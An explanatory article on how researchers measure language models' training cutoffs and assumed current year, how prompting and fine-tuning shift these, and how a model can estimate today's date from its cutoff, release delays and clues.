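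A model can score points on questions about events after its cutoff by guessing. If a question asks which of two tennis players won a semi-final, a guess will be right half the time. The grader can also score answers too highly. The researchers warn that it might give full marks to a model that says George Foreman is still alive when asked when he died. One model they checked scored full marks on 8% of these post-cutoff questions, which makes the cutoff less sharp but still visible in the scores.

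Just over half of the questions come from two British news outlets, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, and all come from English-language media. The resulting cutoff applies to that kind of news, and a model's knowledge of Polish politics or software libraries could end at a different time.

### Finding the drop

Scores on single questions jump between 0 and 2, so a drop is hard to date by eye. Pęzik and colleagues used PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that finds changepoints, the dates at which the average level of a series shifts. It considers ways of dividing the scores into consecutive stretches and chooses the one with the lowest cost. A common version of the cost is:

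cost = Σ (score − average of its stretch)² + penalty × number of changepoints

Suppose eight questions in date order get the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the penalty is 2. With no changepoint, the average is 1 and the squared distances from it add up to 6. With one changepoint in the middle, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25. The squared distances from them add up to 1.5, and the penalty brings the cost to 3.5. The best division with two changepoints costs 5.25, because the slightly better fit does not make up for the second penalty. So the algorithm reports one drop, after the fourth question.

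The number of drops PELT finds in a model's knowledge depends partly on the penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, PELT divides the same eight scores at five changepoints, one for every change in value. It also fits the scores as a series of steps, so it will turn a gradual decline into one or more sudden drops.

Qian and colleagues used a simpler rule for their economic facts. They measured a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, when it should know a lot, and set a threshold halfway between that accuracy and chance. If a model was right 67% of the time in those years and chance is 27%, the threshold is 47%. Under this rule, the model's knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above the threshold.

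They first excluded the 47% of numerical questions that a model could have answered by repeating the previous month's figure. Otherwise, a model with no knowledge of June could have scored well by repeating May's figures.

The table compares the methods' results. Pęzik and colleagues did not record a self-reported cutoff for GPT-5, so that date comes from Qian and colleagues, who tested only the last three models.

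| Model | Declared | Self-reported | Drops in knowledge of news | End of knowledge of economic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct or Nov 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | – |
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Jun 2024, Oct 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Jan–Mar 2023 |
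| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | Apr–Jun 2021 |

Llama 3.3's knowledge of economic figures ended about two years before its knowledge of the news. Much of this difference probably arises because a monthly exchange rate appears in far fewer articles than an election does. Some of it may come from the rule used to decide where a model's knowledge ends. When Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds from halfway to a third of the way above chance, the estimates for GPT-5 hardly changed, but the gap between when GPT-4o's knowledge ended and when it stopped claiming to know things grew from one quarter to six quarters.

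Repeating the news test can also move a date slightly. The live leaderboard now puts GPT-OSS-120B's drop in August 2023 instead of September.

### Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B

xAI's Grok-4 is the easiest case. It averaged 1.67 points out of 2 on news from January 2021 until November 2024. Its monthly average then fell from 1.71 in October to 1.25 in November, 1.00 in December and 0.23 in January 2025. PELT found two changepoints about six weeks apart, but a single decline over three months describes the figures just as well. The test result matches xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024, while the model's own answer is about a year too early.

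GPT-OSS-120B's results are harder to interpret because its knowledge of the news was limited throughout. It averaged 0.72 on news from before September 2023 and 0.19 on later news. It refused only a third of the later questions, so most of its lost points came from wrong answers. OpenAI's declared cutoff of July 2024 could still be correct, because the model scored slightly higher on news from 2024 than on news from 2025, but the scores are too low to show when in 2024 its data stopped.

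Claude Sonnet 4 has two drops nearly two years apart:

| Period | Average score | Refused | Average when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 1.02 |

The last column, which is not from Pęzik and colleagues, divides the average score by the share of questions the model answered, assuming that a refusal scores 0. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4's answers were equally good before and after February 2023, so the first drop in its average score came entirely from more frequent refusals. It may have learned about fewer of the later events and correctly declined to answer, or it may have become more cautious about events it did know. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, but GPT-5's correct "guesses" about share prices make the second a serious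 possibility.

### Whether several drops are stages of training

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops may correspond to stages of training. On this reading, Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on a large collection of text ending in early 2023 and later added a smaller amount running to late 2024.

Training stages can leave traces of this kind. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that after OLMo 2's second pre-training stage, the current year implied by its verb tenses had moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Claude Sonnet 4's monthly scores on the live leaderboard also fit the idea. They fell to 0.54 in April 2024 and recovered to 1.21 in November. November's questions were probably no easier than April's, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse on them. Claude's scores would not have recovered if its knowledge were simply running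 out, so Anthropic probably added recent text, though perhaps not in a separate stage.

The main reason for doubt is that the first drop falls in February 2023 for 12 of the 35 models, which come from nine developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere, AI21 and Moonshot). It is very unlikely that all nine ended a training stage on news from the same month.

A shared cause is more likely, and the obvious candidate is a change in the supply of text. Many developers use Common Crawl or collections made from it, so a change there would affect all of them. Cheng and colleagues mention that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from its recent batches and stopped collecting them because of copyright concerns. If other news publishers also withdrew their articles in 2023, models would have learned less about events from then on, and a test based on news articles would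 be especially likely to show it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that such withdrawals caused the February drop.

The questions could also have become harder. Grok-4's score fell from 1.96 on questions from February 2023 to 1.54 on those from March, then rose to 1.77 for April, which suggests that the March questions were unusually hard. This may partly explain why other models' scores dropped exactly when they did, but not why they stayed low, because the best-informed models did as well on questions from 2023 as on those from 2022. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.78 for 2022 and 1.80 for 2023, and GPT-5 averaged 1.77 and 1.76.

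Other pairs of drops may be gradual declines that PELT has turned into steps. GPT-5's changepoints are in June and October 2024, but its monthly scores fall fairly steadily from 1.86 in May to 0.03 in December.

The last drop is therefore the better guide to where a model's training data end. An earlier drop indicates that the model has less knowledge after that date, or is less likely to use the knowledge it has. To attribute an earlier drop to a training stage, researchers would need to see the training data, which are available for OLMo but not for Claude.

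### Why models often place their cutoff too early

People keep writing about a month for years after it ends, in court reports, obituaries, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions. So when a developer stops collecting text, most of what people will write about the last few months does not exist yet.

Suppose that the events of each month lead to 1,000 web pages during that month and another 100 pages in every later month. A developer collects all of them until the end of December 2025:

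| Month of the events | Pages from that month | Pages from later months | Total in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| December 2022 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 4,600 |
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| June 2025 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| December 2025 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, every month is equally eventful, but the training data contain seven times as much about December 2020 as about December 2025. A model that placed its cutoff at the last month with at least 2,000 pages would answer February 2025, ten months too early.

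Real training data contain few mentions of recent years. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the pre-training data of OLMo 2, which run to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. A shortage of text from the last few months cannot alone explain such a long gap, and old pages in new web crawls probably contribute to it.

Test scores often fade before the declared cutoff too. GPT-5's monthly average had halved by July 2024, although OpenAI's declared cutoff is the end of September. Anthropic lists August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5, but its score fell from 1.50 in December 2024 to 0.62 in February 2025 and 0.14 in May. Not every model's scores fade this early. Grok-3 scored 1.61 for November 2024, the last month before its declared cutoff, and 1.03 for December. Perhaps xAI made an effort to include recent text.

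Sparse training data from the last months before a cutoff can explain why a model reports a cutoff several months too early, but not two years too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, yet it did slightly better on news from 2022 than on news from 2021. Claude 3 Opus answered "2021" and also did better on 2022. Neither answer could have been based on where the model's knowledge became sparse.

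The models more likely learned the date from text about older models. September 2021 was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and people have widely copied its answers online. Six later models in Pęzik and colleagues' table also gave September or October 2021, three of them from companies other than OpenAI. Another five, from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, gave October 2023, the declared cutoff of GPT-4o.

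This kind of copying would tend to make a model's stated cutoff too early. A statement such as "my knowledge ends in September 2021" can enter a model's training data only if somebody recorded it before those data ended, so it usually describes an older model. It may come from a web page, or from the fine-tuning examples if the developer used another model to write them. The cluster of identical dates is circumstantial evidence of copying, since nobody has traced a particular model's answer to a particular document.

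An experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues makes it more plausible that a model can learn a false cutoff from fine-tuning. When they shifted every year in the fine-tuning examples by a fixed amount, the year the model gave as the current one shifted by almost exactly the same amount. They did not ask about cutoffs, but a model could easily learn a false one in the same way.

A developer can also use fine-tuning or the prompt to give a model its correct cutoff date. Meta probably did this, because all four Llama models in Pęzik and colleagues' table gave the exact cutoff Meta had declared. Llama 3.3 70B correctly gave December 2023, but it scored 0 on news from October, November and December of that year.

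## Which year a model assumes and how far it can be changed

A model can correctly describe events from 2022 and still answer questions as if the year were 2019. Its training text contains many once-correct answers to questions such as "Which team does LeBron James play for?" Most of these answers are undated, and the question gives no reason to prefer the latest. Researchers first tried to solve this by adding dates to the training text, and later by fine-tuning models to answer as of a chosen year.

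### Dating the training text

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, on about nine million news articles from 2010 to 2018. They put the year in front of each example, as in "year: 2014". Then they tested the model on statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", where the correct answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

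The year prefix improved the answers only slightly. On facts from 2010–2018, the model trained with it scored 29.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, while a model trained on the same articles without years scored 28.1. The model trained without years often gave whichever answer was more prominent over the whole period. For example, it named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, as the head of the British government in 2011, while the model trained with years correctly named David Cameron.

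Neither model had learned any of the facts that changed after 2018, and a prefix with a later year does not supply them. But as the year in the prefix advanced, the dated model's confidence in its old answers fell faster than the other model's, especially for facts that had changed before. This is reasonable, since a footballer who has changed clubs once may well do so again.

The method needs a reliable date for every training text, which most web pages lack. Even a correct publication date can mislead, because an article from 2014 may be about 1989.

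### Fine-tuning for a chosen year

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, started with models already trained on undated text. They used Wikipedia tables to produce 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The answers from Meta's Llama 2, whose training data end in September 2022, fitted 2019 best.

They tried two main ways of updating Llama 2's answers to 2022. One was a prompt ending "as of year 2022, the answer is", with five example questions answered correctly for that year. The other was fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers. They chose these questions because Llama 2 already gave the 2022 answers in some of its attempts. The fine-tuning examples did not mention the year. The scores in the table again measure overlap with the correct answer.

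| Llama 2 70B | Score against 2022 answers | Score against answers from any year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned for 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by 62%, only slightly more than the prompt did. The score in the last column, which also counts answers that were right for other years, barely changed, so neither method can have taught the model much. Both changed which of its remembered answers it gave. Even after fine-tuning, about half of the last column's score came from answers that were right for a year other than 2022.

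As a check, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned another version on answers from random years. That version's answers did not shift towards recent years, so practice with the question format cannot explain the improvement.

The same method works for earlier years. Fine-tuning for 2010 raised the score on that year's answers to as much as 2.8 times its original level. Of the six target years tested, from 2010 to 2023, Llama 2 did best when tuned to 2019, probably because people had not yet written enough about 2022 when its training data ended.

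### Two measures of the current year

A model may tend to give facts from one year but treat a different year as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present.

The first measure uses verb tense. The model completes the prompt "In [year] there" for each year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050. The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" and compare them with the total for "is", "are" and "will". The *associative current year* is the first year for which

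P(was or were) < P(is, are or will)

The present and future tenses count together because a present-tense verb can refer to a future event, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs account for more than 90% of the probability on average in every base model tested.

The second measure, the *declarative current year*, is the average year a model gives in reply to ten prompts, rounded to a whole number. For base models, the prompts include "Today, the year is" and "Write a story. Story: The year is". Models that can follow instructions get questions such as "As of today, what is the year?"

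Tense was a better guide than perplexity, with an average error of 0.85 years across 13 base models. The associative current year was correct for four models, one or two years early for eight and a year late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but the estimate for OLMo 2 7B, whose data end in 2023, was January 2029.

These averages are less impressive than they look, because the training data of all 13 models end in either 2020 or 2023. Answering "2023" for every model would be off by only 1.15 years on average. The method also separated the two groups, which is better evidence for it. Its estimates were 2019 or 2020 for the five models with data to 2020, and between 2021 and 2024 for the eight with data to 2023.

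### Where the two years come from

The associative current year comes from pre-training. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo 2's training text, and applied the same rule to the counts. This gave 2020 for the first stage of pre-training and 2024 for the second. The year implied by the models' own tenses also moved forward between the stages, by two years.

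At the end of pre-training, the years that OLMo 2 1B gave as the current year averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, which is also the year the fine-tuning examples mention most often.

To find out what the examples contributed, the researchers deleted every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of them. A model fine-tuned on the rest still answered consistently, but it gave the year as 2021. When the researchers shifted every year in the full set by a fixed amount, the declarative year moved by the same amount in seven of eight models and by within a year of that amount in the eighth. Learning to follow instructions therefore makes the answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

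The next experiments examined the activations of OLMo 2 7B, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for every token at each of its layers. The researchers ran pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". While the model processed one prompt, they changed a single weighted combination of the activations at the last token of the year to the value it had in the other prompt. This was enough to switch the tense of the next word, and it worked from the 4th layer to the 22nd.

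A randomly chosen combination succeeded in only 14% of pairs, the ones in which the tense didn't need to change. Values from prompts such as "In summary there" also mostly failed, but values from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers. In those layers, the model seems to represent something about any number that looks like a year, even if it isn't a date.

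The researchers switched off small parts of the network, one token at a time, to see which affected the declarative year. They used four wordings: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". The parts that mattered differed between wordings. The most influential token was often the first in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. With the tense prompts, the year itself mattered most. The two measures therefore seem to depend on different processes, although another method might find a connection.

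### Trying to change both years

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried three methods of moving both years to the same target in OLMo 2 1B. The first was a system prompt, "The current year is [target year]", given to a version they had fine-tuned with such prompts. The second used the models fine-tuned on shifted years. The third was weight editing, which calculates a small change to a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one type of prompt. They made one edit for the declarative year and another for the associative year.

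Each cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

| Target | System prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit for declarative year | Edit for associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
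| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Across system prompts giving each of the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the declarative year matched the target 94.6% of the time and the associative year 1.7% of the time. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target.

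Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the associative year forward, to 2040 and 2050, but never back before 2020. Pre-training text probably contains so many sentences like "In 2005 there was" that a comparatively small set of examples cannot outweigh them. It contains far less about 2035, so fine-tuning has less to outweigh. The attempt to reach 2223 probably failed because adding 200 years to modern dates puts most of them after 2100, so fine-tuning barely affects the years just after 2023.

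The researchers also tested the system prompt on nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, always stated the target year given in the prompt, but their associative year, which is inferred from their tenses, matched it for only 0.6%, 1.1% and 53.3% of targets, respectively. By contrast, Gemma 3 4B's associative year matched the target more often (39.9%) than its stated year did (23.1%).

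Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot reliably change the associative year, and larger models did not consistently do better. Still, the largest Qwen model matched more than half of 351 possible years exactly, so it must have been using the prompt to choose its tenses. That model is also much smaller than today's leading models, so the conclusion may not hold for them.

### A belief about the present or a habit of language

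A person who learns that it is 2041 will give that year when asked and will also say "in 2035 there was". Most of the models gave the year but did not switch to the past tense for 2035. One explanation is that completions of "In 2035 there" reflect word statistics that are unrelated to the model's estimate of the present date. The counts support this, since they show the same change between the two stages of pre-training without using a model.

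Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave OLMo 2 models 29 prompts that named an event but no year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models were more likely to use the past tense throughout, even for events in 2026 and 2028. This evidence is weaker, because sentences that begin "During the" are usually about the past, and a small model may not have learned when the event will take place.

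The switch of tense that marks the associative year also appears with other verbs and in quite different sentences. The model has learned a general pattern in how people write about years, and the pattern changes close to the end of its training data. Tense is therefore a useful clue to the training cutoff, but a poor measure of what the model would treat as the present after reading today's date.

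The declarative year has the opposite weakness, since a model can repeat a year from its prompt without using it for anything else. An ordinary belief about the present should affect many kinds of answer and change them together, which neither measure alone can establish. A model could also have such a belief even if its tenses do not change, just as people who write last year's date on a form in January still know what year it is. A better test would give the model a date and then set tasks that depend on it, such as working out somebody's age or whether a guarantee has expired.

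### Internal directions for time

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found that four open models with about eight billion parameters handle the assumed year in a more complicated way than storing it in one place. If it were stored in one place, a developer could change it there and everything else would follow. The researchers used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and blocked the flow of information between different words to see where the year had an effect.

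The year affects the model's answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the year changes the activations for the name "Ronaldo". From the middle layers onward, information about the year also passes directly to the last word of the prompt. The model used both routes for most questions.

Niwa and colleagues then copied the activations for the subject's name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another. In the Ronaldo example, this means moving the 2010 version of "Ronaldo" into the 2020 prompt. The answer for the first year became more likely and the answer for the second less likely, while answers for other years hardly changed. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other people and organisations, had at most about a quarter of the effect. The representation of the year is largely specific to each subject, so changing a single "year" setting would probably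 not shift all of a model's facts to the same year. The study covered only facts that the models already dated correctly, and the pattern could be less clear for other facts.

Broader historical periods are easier to control. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models do the same tasks in the role of a modern writer and in the role of a writer from an earlier era. They used the average difference in activations between the two roles as a direction for that era. When they added the direction for early modern English to a model's activations and asked how to live a good life, the model replied "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue".

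The model's spelling shifted further back in time than its knowledge. With An and colleagues' best method for Qwen2.5-14B, 26% of the people, places and things the model named still came from after the target era. When they removed the part of the direction that represented style, more later knowledge appeared in the answers for the oldest era, so the old style seems to help keep modern facts out. The study counts everything from 1700 to the present as "Modern" English, so these directions could not make a model answer for 2015 instead of 2025.

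Some evidence also suggests that models have an internal reference point in time. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that larger models, when judging how similar pairs of years were, behaved as if they were viewing them from a particular date. They judged years the same distance apart to be more similar the further those years were from that date. People often do the same, and may see 1520 and 1530 as closer together than 2010 and 2020. The study attributes this partly to training data covering some periods more than others, so it does not show that models use the reference point as the present date.

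### Outdated bird names

Fine-tuning can also change the period a model appears to assume, even when the training data doesn't mention dates. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, December 2025). The model then answered questions on unrelated subjects as if the present were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

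Old bird names can help a historian date a text, and fine-tuning a model on them may work through the same link between the names and their period. The model has learned from nineteenth-century books in which these names appear alongside the science and politics of the time, so making the names more likely could also make the rest of that writing more likely.

This may also help explain why fine-tuning on shifted years changed the tenses so little. Moving every date in a modern set of examples back by 35 years puts websites and smartphones under 1980s dates, so the text does not resemble any real period that the model could imitate. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments used different models and measured different behaviour. A developer who fine-tunes a model on an old archive should check its answers on subjects that the archive does not cover.

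### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to change the assumed year is to tell the model that its knowledge ends on a certain date. Researchers want this to work so that they can test forecasts on past events. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models "your memory ends on December 31" of a chosen year, then asked three types of question.

The first type was about facts that had changed, such as who was president. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B switched to the earlier answer 82.5% of the time on average. The second was about the meaning of words, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010. The success rate was 70.0%, but any shift towards the older meaning counted as a success, and random changes would produce one about half the time.

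The third type of question was about the consequences of events that the question did not mention. One example was whether, from the standpoint of 2015, EU citizens would still be able to work freely in Britain in 2021. A model with no knowledge of the Brexit vote should answer yes. The three models changed their answers to these questions only 19.2% of the time. Two models trained to reason at length did better with the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers 72.3% of the time and OpenAI's o3 did so 47.8% of the time.

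These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, reused the prompt and collection but kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o changed its answer on 56.7% of the questions about consequences, compared with 14.4% in the original experiment.

Asai and colleagues improved the results by having the model state its cutoff in one sentence, recall a relevant fact with its date, and then answer. This raised GPT-4o's success on those questions from 50.5% to 66.4% under a stricter measure that required the correct answer for the cutoff date. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 25.1%, perhaps because the model recalled later events while reasoning.

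They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with a cutoff at or before the year of the event. When the cutoff was the year of the event, the two recall steps raised the model's success rate from 67.3% to 91.0%. But the correct answer was always "no", so part of the improvement may have come from the steps making the model more likely to deny things in general.

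Changing a model's answer is also easier than removing the influence of what it knows. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from a forecasting competition and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models had probably learned the outcomes of some questions in training, while the others were settled after all the models' training data ended. If the instruction worked, the models should forecast both sets about equally well.

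The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A 90% forecast for something that happens scores 0.01, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose outcomes could have been in their training data. The reduction was 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

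The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data cover most or all of that quarter, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data end in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions about events that neither model's training data covered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from having the events in its training data.

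Reading a model's reasoning would not have revealed this. In the three models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning did not refer to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger remaining advantage on the earlier questions than the other six models (0.097 points compared with 0.067).

### Choosing a method

A developer who only wants a model to state the right date should put the date in the system prompt and include such prompts in the fine-tuning data. OLMo 2 1B gave the exact target year 50.7% of the time without such fine-tuning and 94.6% with it. This approach does not ensure that the model's tenses or facts will fit the date.

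A prompt with the year and a few examples is almost as effective as fine-tuning at getting a model to give the latest facts it learned in training. Fine-tuning is useful when users will not include a date in their questions. Neither method can supply facts about events after the training data ends, which require further training or an outside source. Further training takes fewer steps when the training text is dated. Dhingra and colleagues updated their dated model with 2019 news in 10,000 steps, and it did as well as one trained from the same starting point for 300,000 steps on all the years together. It also kept its older knowledge, while the model trained without dates lost some.

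Weight editing is suitable for a narrow correction, such as changing a model's answer to "What year is it?". An edit is unlikely to carry over to other signs of the date, since each edit in the experiments left the other measure almost unchanged.

Fine-tuning can bring a model close to the language of an earlier period. In tests by Underwood and colleagues, a small Qwen model chose the right words to fill gaps in texts from 1831–1930 only 8.6% of the time. A fine-tuned version was right 36.2% of the time, close to the 39.5% scored by talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931. The fine-tuned version was further behind talkie at recognising longer passages that suited a particular writer and subject, scoring 14.9% to talkie's 24.9%.

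The only dependable way to make a model genuinely ignorant of later events is to leave those events out of its training text, and even talkie's makers did not fully succeed in doing so. The resulting model is also less capable. Underwood and colleagues found that models trained only on historical text assigned the best probabilities to authentic period answers, but wrote worse answers of their own than commercial models did.

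## Estimating today's date and weighing evidence about it

A model with no date in its prompt can still make a useful estimate of the present date. The present cannot be earlier than the end of its training data, and developers usually replace a model within a few years. The estimate is a sum of three terms:

now = cutoff + release delay + time since release

The release delay is the time between the end of the training data and the model's release, and the last term is how long the model has been in use. A model that answers with its cutoff year in effect sets both to zero.

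### Filling in the three terms

If the developer has told the model its cutoff, the model should use that date. Otherwise it has to rely on its own impression, which is usually too early but sometimes too late. A model whose knowledge seems to thin out in March 2026 could treat any month from March to December as a likely cutoff and give earlier months a small probability.

A model can't learn its own release delay from its training data, because it is released after that data ends, but the data can include the delays of earlier models. The delays below are counted from the end of the cutoff month. The dates for Claude come from Anthropic's overview of its models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and the release months in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported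 its release. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cutoff comes from the software vendor Tabbit, which cites Google's documentation, and the release month comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2–3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3–4 |
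| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 2026 | 12–13 |

The delays since the middle of 2026 are much shorter than the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though most of them come from one company. Google's delays may have shortened too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026, and the company had published a card for Gemini 3.8 Flash by September 2, according to its *Model cards*. If Google released the two models in order, the delay for Gemini 3.6 Flash was at most about five months.

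When the delay is getting shorter, a model trying to date itself will tend to overestimate its own delay, because its training data describe older models, which had longer delays.

The time since release is harder to estimate because it depends on how people use the model. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.1 available for at least a year, and programmers often leave an old model running in software that works. But many people switch to the newest model, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 12 weeks after Fable 5, then Fable 5.2 10 weeks after that. The time since release can also be negative, since developers and outside testers use a model before its release.

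### A worked example

Suppose a model's training data end on June 30, 2026. If its release delay is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 16 months, and its time in use so far anything from 0 to 18 months, each averages 9 months. The average total is therefore 18 months, which puts the central estimate of today's date at the end of December 2027.

The probability of each year is its share of the area of a rectangle, with the possible delays along one side (14 months) and the possible times since release along the other (18 months). Every point in the rectangle is equally likely, and the rectangle's area is 14 × 18 = 252. The year is still 2026 only if the delay and the time since release add up to less than 6 months. Because the delay is at least 2 months, the points that meet this condition form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 4 months and an area of 8. The probability of 2026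 is therefore 8 ÷ 252, or about 3%.

The opposite corner, where the terms add up to more than 30 months, gives 3% for 2029. The average falls exactly at the end of 2027, so 2027 and 2028 get 47% each. The date has a 90% probability of being between the end of January 2027 and the end of November 2028.

The ranges are assumptions, and the answer changes a lot with them. Someone who knows that Fable 5.1 had a two-month delay can fix the second term, which makes every date from September 2026 to February 2028 equally likely. The last column of the next table also changes the third term, replacing even use over 18 months with a number of conversations that halves every six months and never quite reaches zero.

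| Year | Delay of 2–16 months | Delay of 2 months | Delay of 2 months, use halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% | 22% | 37% |
| 2027 | 47% | 67% | 47% |
| 2028 | 47% | 11% | 12% |
| 2029 or later | 3% | 0% | 4% |

The first version can overshoot badly. It gives only 3% to 2026, but everyone who used Fable 5.1 in its first four months did so that year. The zero in the middle column is also a fault. Under Bayes' rule, a model that starts by giving 2029 zero probability can't raise it, whatever the evidence. A sensible estimate gives at least a little probability to every year after the cutoff.

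### Updating on a clue

The conversation may contain clues to the date. Suppose a user uploads a shop receipt dated March 14, 2027 and asks for help getting a refund. The likelihoods here are invented, and each is the share of that year's conversations that would include such a receipt. 2026 has a tiny likelihood because the receipt could be misprinted or part of a test.

| Year | Before the receipt | Likelihood | After the receipt |
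|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 22.2% | 0.0001 | 0.3% |
| 2027 | 66.7% | 0.01 | 96.5% |
| 2028 | 11.1% | 0.002 | 3.2% |

Starting from the wider range of delays would give 2027 a probability of 83%. The receipt also narrows the date within the year. Unless the receipt is misdated, the present date is March 14 or later, and people usually ask for refunds soon after a purchase, so the best guess is spring 2027.

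Most documents give only limited information about the present date. A date in an uploaded file sets an earliest date for the conversation, but a user may upload a contract that is ten years old. An unfamiliar product name favours a later date only slightly if the product is obscure, since the model may not have learned about it anyway. Plans can suggest a latest date. Someone who asks where to stay during the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles is almost certainly writing before the games end.

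### Answering the user

When a user asks what year it is, a model that hasn't been given the date could reply that it has no access to a clock. This is true but unhelpful, because the model has a lot of information about the likely year. The opposite mistake is to state the cutoff year as fact, which would be wrong between 63% and 97% of the time under the three sets of assumptions above.

A better reply gives the estimate and the reason for the uncertainty: "It's probably 2027, though I can't check the date. My training data ends in June 2026, and people often use models like me for a year or more after that. Your phone will have the exact date." If the user has already accepted that the model can't be sure and wants its best guess, the model should name one year.

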